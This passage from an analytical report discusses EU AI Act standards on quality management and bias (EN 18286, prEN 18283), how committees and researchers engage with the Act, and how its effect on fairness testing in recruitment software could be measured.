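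The JRC brief accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It calls for criteria for choosing them and evidence that the choice suits the system. Providers would still make that choice but would have to justify it under common rules.

EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises and controls its work (quality management), is the only standard for the Act to have completed the whole process. The draft failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The final version was out by the end of July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it. A provider that followed it in August had no presumption of conformity, because the Commission did not cite the standard until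 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

### The draft standard on bias

The most important standard for software fairness, prEN 18283 ("Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems"), is still a draft. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from choices in the algorithm's design, according to the project page in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A companion draft, prEN 18284, covers dataset quality, including how to measure whether datasets are representative and complete.

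James Davenport of the University of Bath, who convenes the working group responsible for both drafts, has published the most detailed public outline of the bias draft. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025) listed the contents of the June 2025 version. It began with requirements for managing bias, tied to the provider's risk and quality management, followed by a process for assessing bias in datasets and a set of measures. Two further chapters specified methods for reducing bias and for reducing its impact, each with separate parts for raw data and for annotations, the labels that people attach to the data. Separating the two is useful because collecting more applications will not correct biased labels, such as the gradings given by the St George's panel.

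Two years after the Commission's request, the group was still looking for help with the part on measures of bias, which a tester would need most. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to it. The group later reviewed both drafts at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and circulated a new version of the bias draft in March. ETUC responded with proposals for more guidance on mitigation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

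The draft's official scope covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by their own specification of the system. At St George's, the specification itself included penalties for women and for non-European names. If the final standard covered only bias the provider does not want, a program like that could comply and still discriminate. The scope also says "in the context of the AI Act", and the Act requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, whether they want them or not. The standard's requirements will have to make that link clear.

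DIN lists an English version of the draft bias standard dated November 2026. National bodies normally publish drafts in this form to collect comments, so the text can still change. The quality management standard was cited in the Official Journal about a year after the start of its public enquiry, when national members comment and vote. At the same pace, the bias standard would be cited around November 2027, a few weeks before the duties start. Providers will therefore have to design their tests from a draft or wait for the final version.

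Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard that passes its enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next edition. This saves time, but if the first edition has a weak bias test, companies could rely on that test while the committee prepares a better one.

### How it differs from existing guidance

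European bodies have already adopted two international documents on bias. TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (CEN-CENELEC, 2023), is a technical report, which describes a subject. TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024), is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full standard.

| Document | Content | Systems covered | Presumption of conformity |
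|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24027 (Europe, 2023) | Ways to measure and assess bias | AI systems, especially those that aid decisions | No |
| TS 12791 (Europe, 2024) | Techniques for treating unwanted bias | Machine learning that predicts a category or a number | No |
| prEN 18283 (draft, 2026) | Requirements for assessing and treating bias | AI systems under the Act | Only after citation in the Official Journal |

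Developers can already use TR 24027 to help choose a fairness measure and TS 12791 to help choose a method for reducing bias. TS 12791 would suit a credit-scoring model, but it was not written for a chatbot that drafts job references.

Neither specifies how much bias is too much. Davis and Schmidt (2025) write in *Standardised bias?* that the existing documents avoid directly addressing what bias is and how to mitigate it properly, because an international body would struggle to agree on that. Danish Standards similarly states in its description of a bias specification that the document leaves readers to determine which biases are unwanted and gives no guidance on what is fair.

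According to the JRC brief, international AI standards mostly protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people affected. A lender that loses money because its model misjudges group B has a problem under either approach. If the lender profits from refusing good applicants in group B, that is a risk to be managed only under the Act's approach.

### Why nobody standardised the rule on sensitive data

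Testing for bias by ethnic origin usually requires data that EU law restricts. In June 2025 Davenport reported that his group was not standardising Article 10(5), the original exception for such data. His reasons were that the article is "a conditional permission, not a requirement", and that the committee had no earlier work to build on and lacked the specific expertise. He asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled", and again invited help.

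The first reason is only partly convincing. A provider does not have to use the permission, so there is no general duty that a standard could break into steps. But a provider that does use it must meet every condition, and a standard could help by setting out how. For example, it could require the provider to run paired tests with invented applicants first, then explain in writing what those tests could not detect.

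The second reason is stronger. Whether a test of ethnic bias is strictly necessary depends on how serious the possible discrimination is, what other data exist and how great the privacy risk is. Engineers can supply evidence on each point, but a data protection authority or a court has to weigh the three together. The 2026 amendments kept both phrases when they moved the exception to Article 4a, so the difficulty Davenport described remains. It now also affects employers and cities, which are less likely than a software company to have specialists in bias testing.

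### Who should settle questions of rights

Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act leaves difficult moral questions, including how to assess and reduce bias, to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, but if they wait for companies, trade unions and consumer groups to agree, they may never get an answer. A standard can also be too vague to help or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers.

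Participation is also uneven. In spring 2025, 195 members and observers were eligible for a diversity survey of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards. The 34 national bodies cast the votes, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) does not have an expert in each of them. In slides from a January event published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part and that its right to give an opinion has "limited teeth".

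Outsiders have difficulty following how harmonised standards are written. In 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but it did not rule on the agendas, minutes and membership lists of the committees that write them. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, concerned these records. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called the issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

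Supporters of standards reply that engineers need a common procedure. Davis and Schmidt themselves accept that standards can add legal certainty and that specialists can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a law. Without a standard, individual providers rather than parliament make the moral choices, usually in documents that applicants never see.

Courts also have the final say, because the presumption of conformity is rebuttable and covers only the Act's requirements, not the separate directives on discrimination. A rejected applicant can therefore sue an employer whose software fully complies with the standard. In the James Elliott case (2016), an Irish dispute over defective building stone, the Court of Justice held that it can interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

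This reply is legally sound but weaker in practice. Providers of recruitment software will assess their own compliance, and few rejected applicants go to court, so for most products the standard may be the only detailed check. The objection is therefore strongest against clauses that make a value choice, such as one requiring equal approval rates for every kind of system, and weak against a clause on sample size. It would be reasonable to leave procedures and statistics to the committee and let lawmakers or regulators decide how large a gap is acceptable in a given use. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups, takes a similar position on employment in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, insisting that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights.

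### How researchers use the Act

Many researchers mention regulation, but it can influence their work to very different degrees. One way to judge its influence is to consider what would have to change in a paper if the law did not exist.

Some papers use regulation as motivation for their research. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) begin with the spread of AI regulations that call for fairness testing, then address the shortage of data on people's protected attributes. They combine separate datasets that share some fields to build synthetic records for the testing. The regulations make the problem more urgent, but their statistical method does not depend on them. The software engineering papers that list legal penalties among the effects of unfair software also use regulation as motivation.

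Other papers treat the Act as a source of requirements. Deck, Müller and colleagues (*Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, 2024) read it as a way to move duties about discrimination from the courtroom to the design stage, and work out what that means for detecting and correcting bias. Meding's analysis of the Act's rules on inputs and outputs takes a similar approach. These papers depend on the Act for their subject, but they are mostly legal and conceptual and do not test whether a development team could meet the requirements they derive.

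The most demanding use of the Act in research is as the criterion a test must meet. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act into measurable requirements for large language models in *COMPL-AI Framework* and scored 12 models against them. They found shortcomings in fairness, among other areas, and in the available benchmarks. They mostly used existing tests that researchers had written before the Act became law, including BBQ, the multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. The Act affected which tests they selected and how they grouped the results. A good score has no legal effect, because the framework is not a harmonised standard.

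Papers of this kind are hard to write while the Act provides no numbers. When Chen, Tang and Storer needed a threshold for biased code, they took it partly from the American four-fifths rule. An example threshold in a European standard might well become as popular as that rule, even if it were meant only as an illustration.

Research also influences the standards. In its request, the Commission requires them to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and Davenport asked for papers as well as committee members. A fairness measure common in research today could therefore enter the standards and later look like something the law introduced.

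Legal analysis has influenced at least one fairness tool. In 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Amazon added conditional demographic disparity to SageMaker Clarify, its software for checking models. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had recommended the measure after studying European case law. This example does not show how many companies use the measure or whether it has reduced discrimination.

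### What practitioners say about regulation

There is less evidence about developers than about researchers. A law could make fairness an explicit product requirement, which the North American manager thought was needed. But clients and deadlines determine most interviewees' priorities, so the Act may affect their work only when a client writes it into a contract. Industry documents also discuss policy less than model repair.

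The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has interviewed providers and deployers in education, employment, migration, policing and public benefits. According to the ETUC newsletter, the resulting report shows that a fundamental rights approach to AI is feasible and supports the trust that innovation needs. These points concern what companies could do and do not show that any company changed a test or delayed a release because of the Act.

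A legal duty to publish audits can result in few public audits, as it has in New York City. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students looked for the audits of 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. The AI Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks could have a similar effect.

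### What would show an effect

Researchers cite the Act and derive requirements from it, but the evidence so far does not show that it changed the methods most researchers use or the way software treats people. The Act did not start the field, because the yearly number of papers was already rising before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It may have contributed to later growth.

A better test of the Act's effect on research would examine the data and methods used in papers. If the Act is influencing research, more experiments should use data from the high-risk purposes it lists, such as recruitment and welfare, and fewer should rely on the Adult income data. Once the final bias standard is published, researchers could also track a measure or procedure in it that was rarely used before. If its use then rose sharply, especially in papers on high-risk systems, the standard would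 be a likely cause. A rise in approval-rate comparisons would be weak evidence, because they were already common.

The most useful data on developers would be dated test plans, bug reports and release decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of recruitment products with a written fairness test rises from 10 to 45 per cent after the duties start, while the share for similar software outside the high-risk list rises from 10 to 25 per cent. This suggests that 15 points of the increase would have happened anyway and that the Act may have caused about 20. To learn whether applicants benefited, researchers would also have to measure how often qualified people in each demographic group reached a recruiter before and after the duties started.

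The postponement makes the Act's effect harder to measure. Researchers cannot observe the effect of duties in force on listed uses until 2028 at the earliest. Some companies also prepared for August 2026 and may have stopped when the date moved. Those that kept their new tests will make results before December 2027 better than they would have been without the Act, so a simple before-and-after comparison could underestimate its effect.

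Because the Act exempts existing products, researchers can also compare old and new recruitment programs sold at the same time under different duties. But providers can choose when to release a product. If those with the weakest tests hurry to release before the deadline, new programs will look fairer than old ones even if the Act improved none of them. To separate the effect of this timing from the Act's own effect, researchers need records of how each provider tested its software before the deadline, and they have about a year left to start collecting them.
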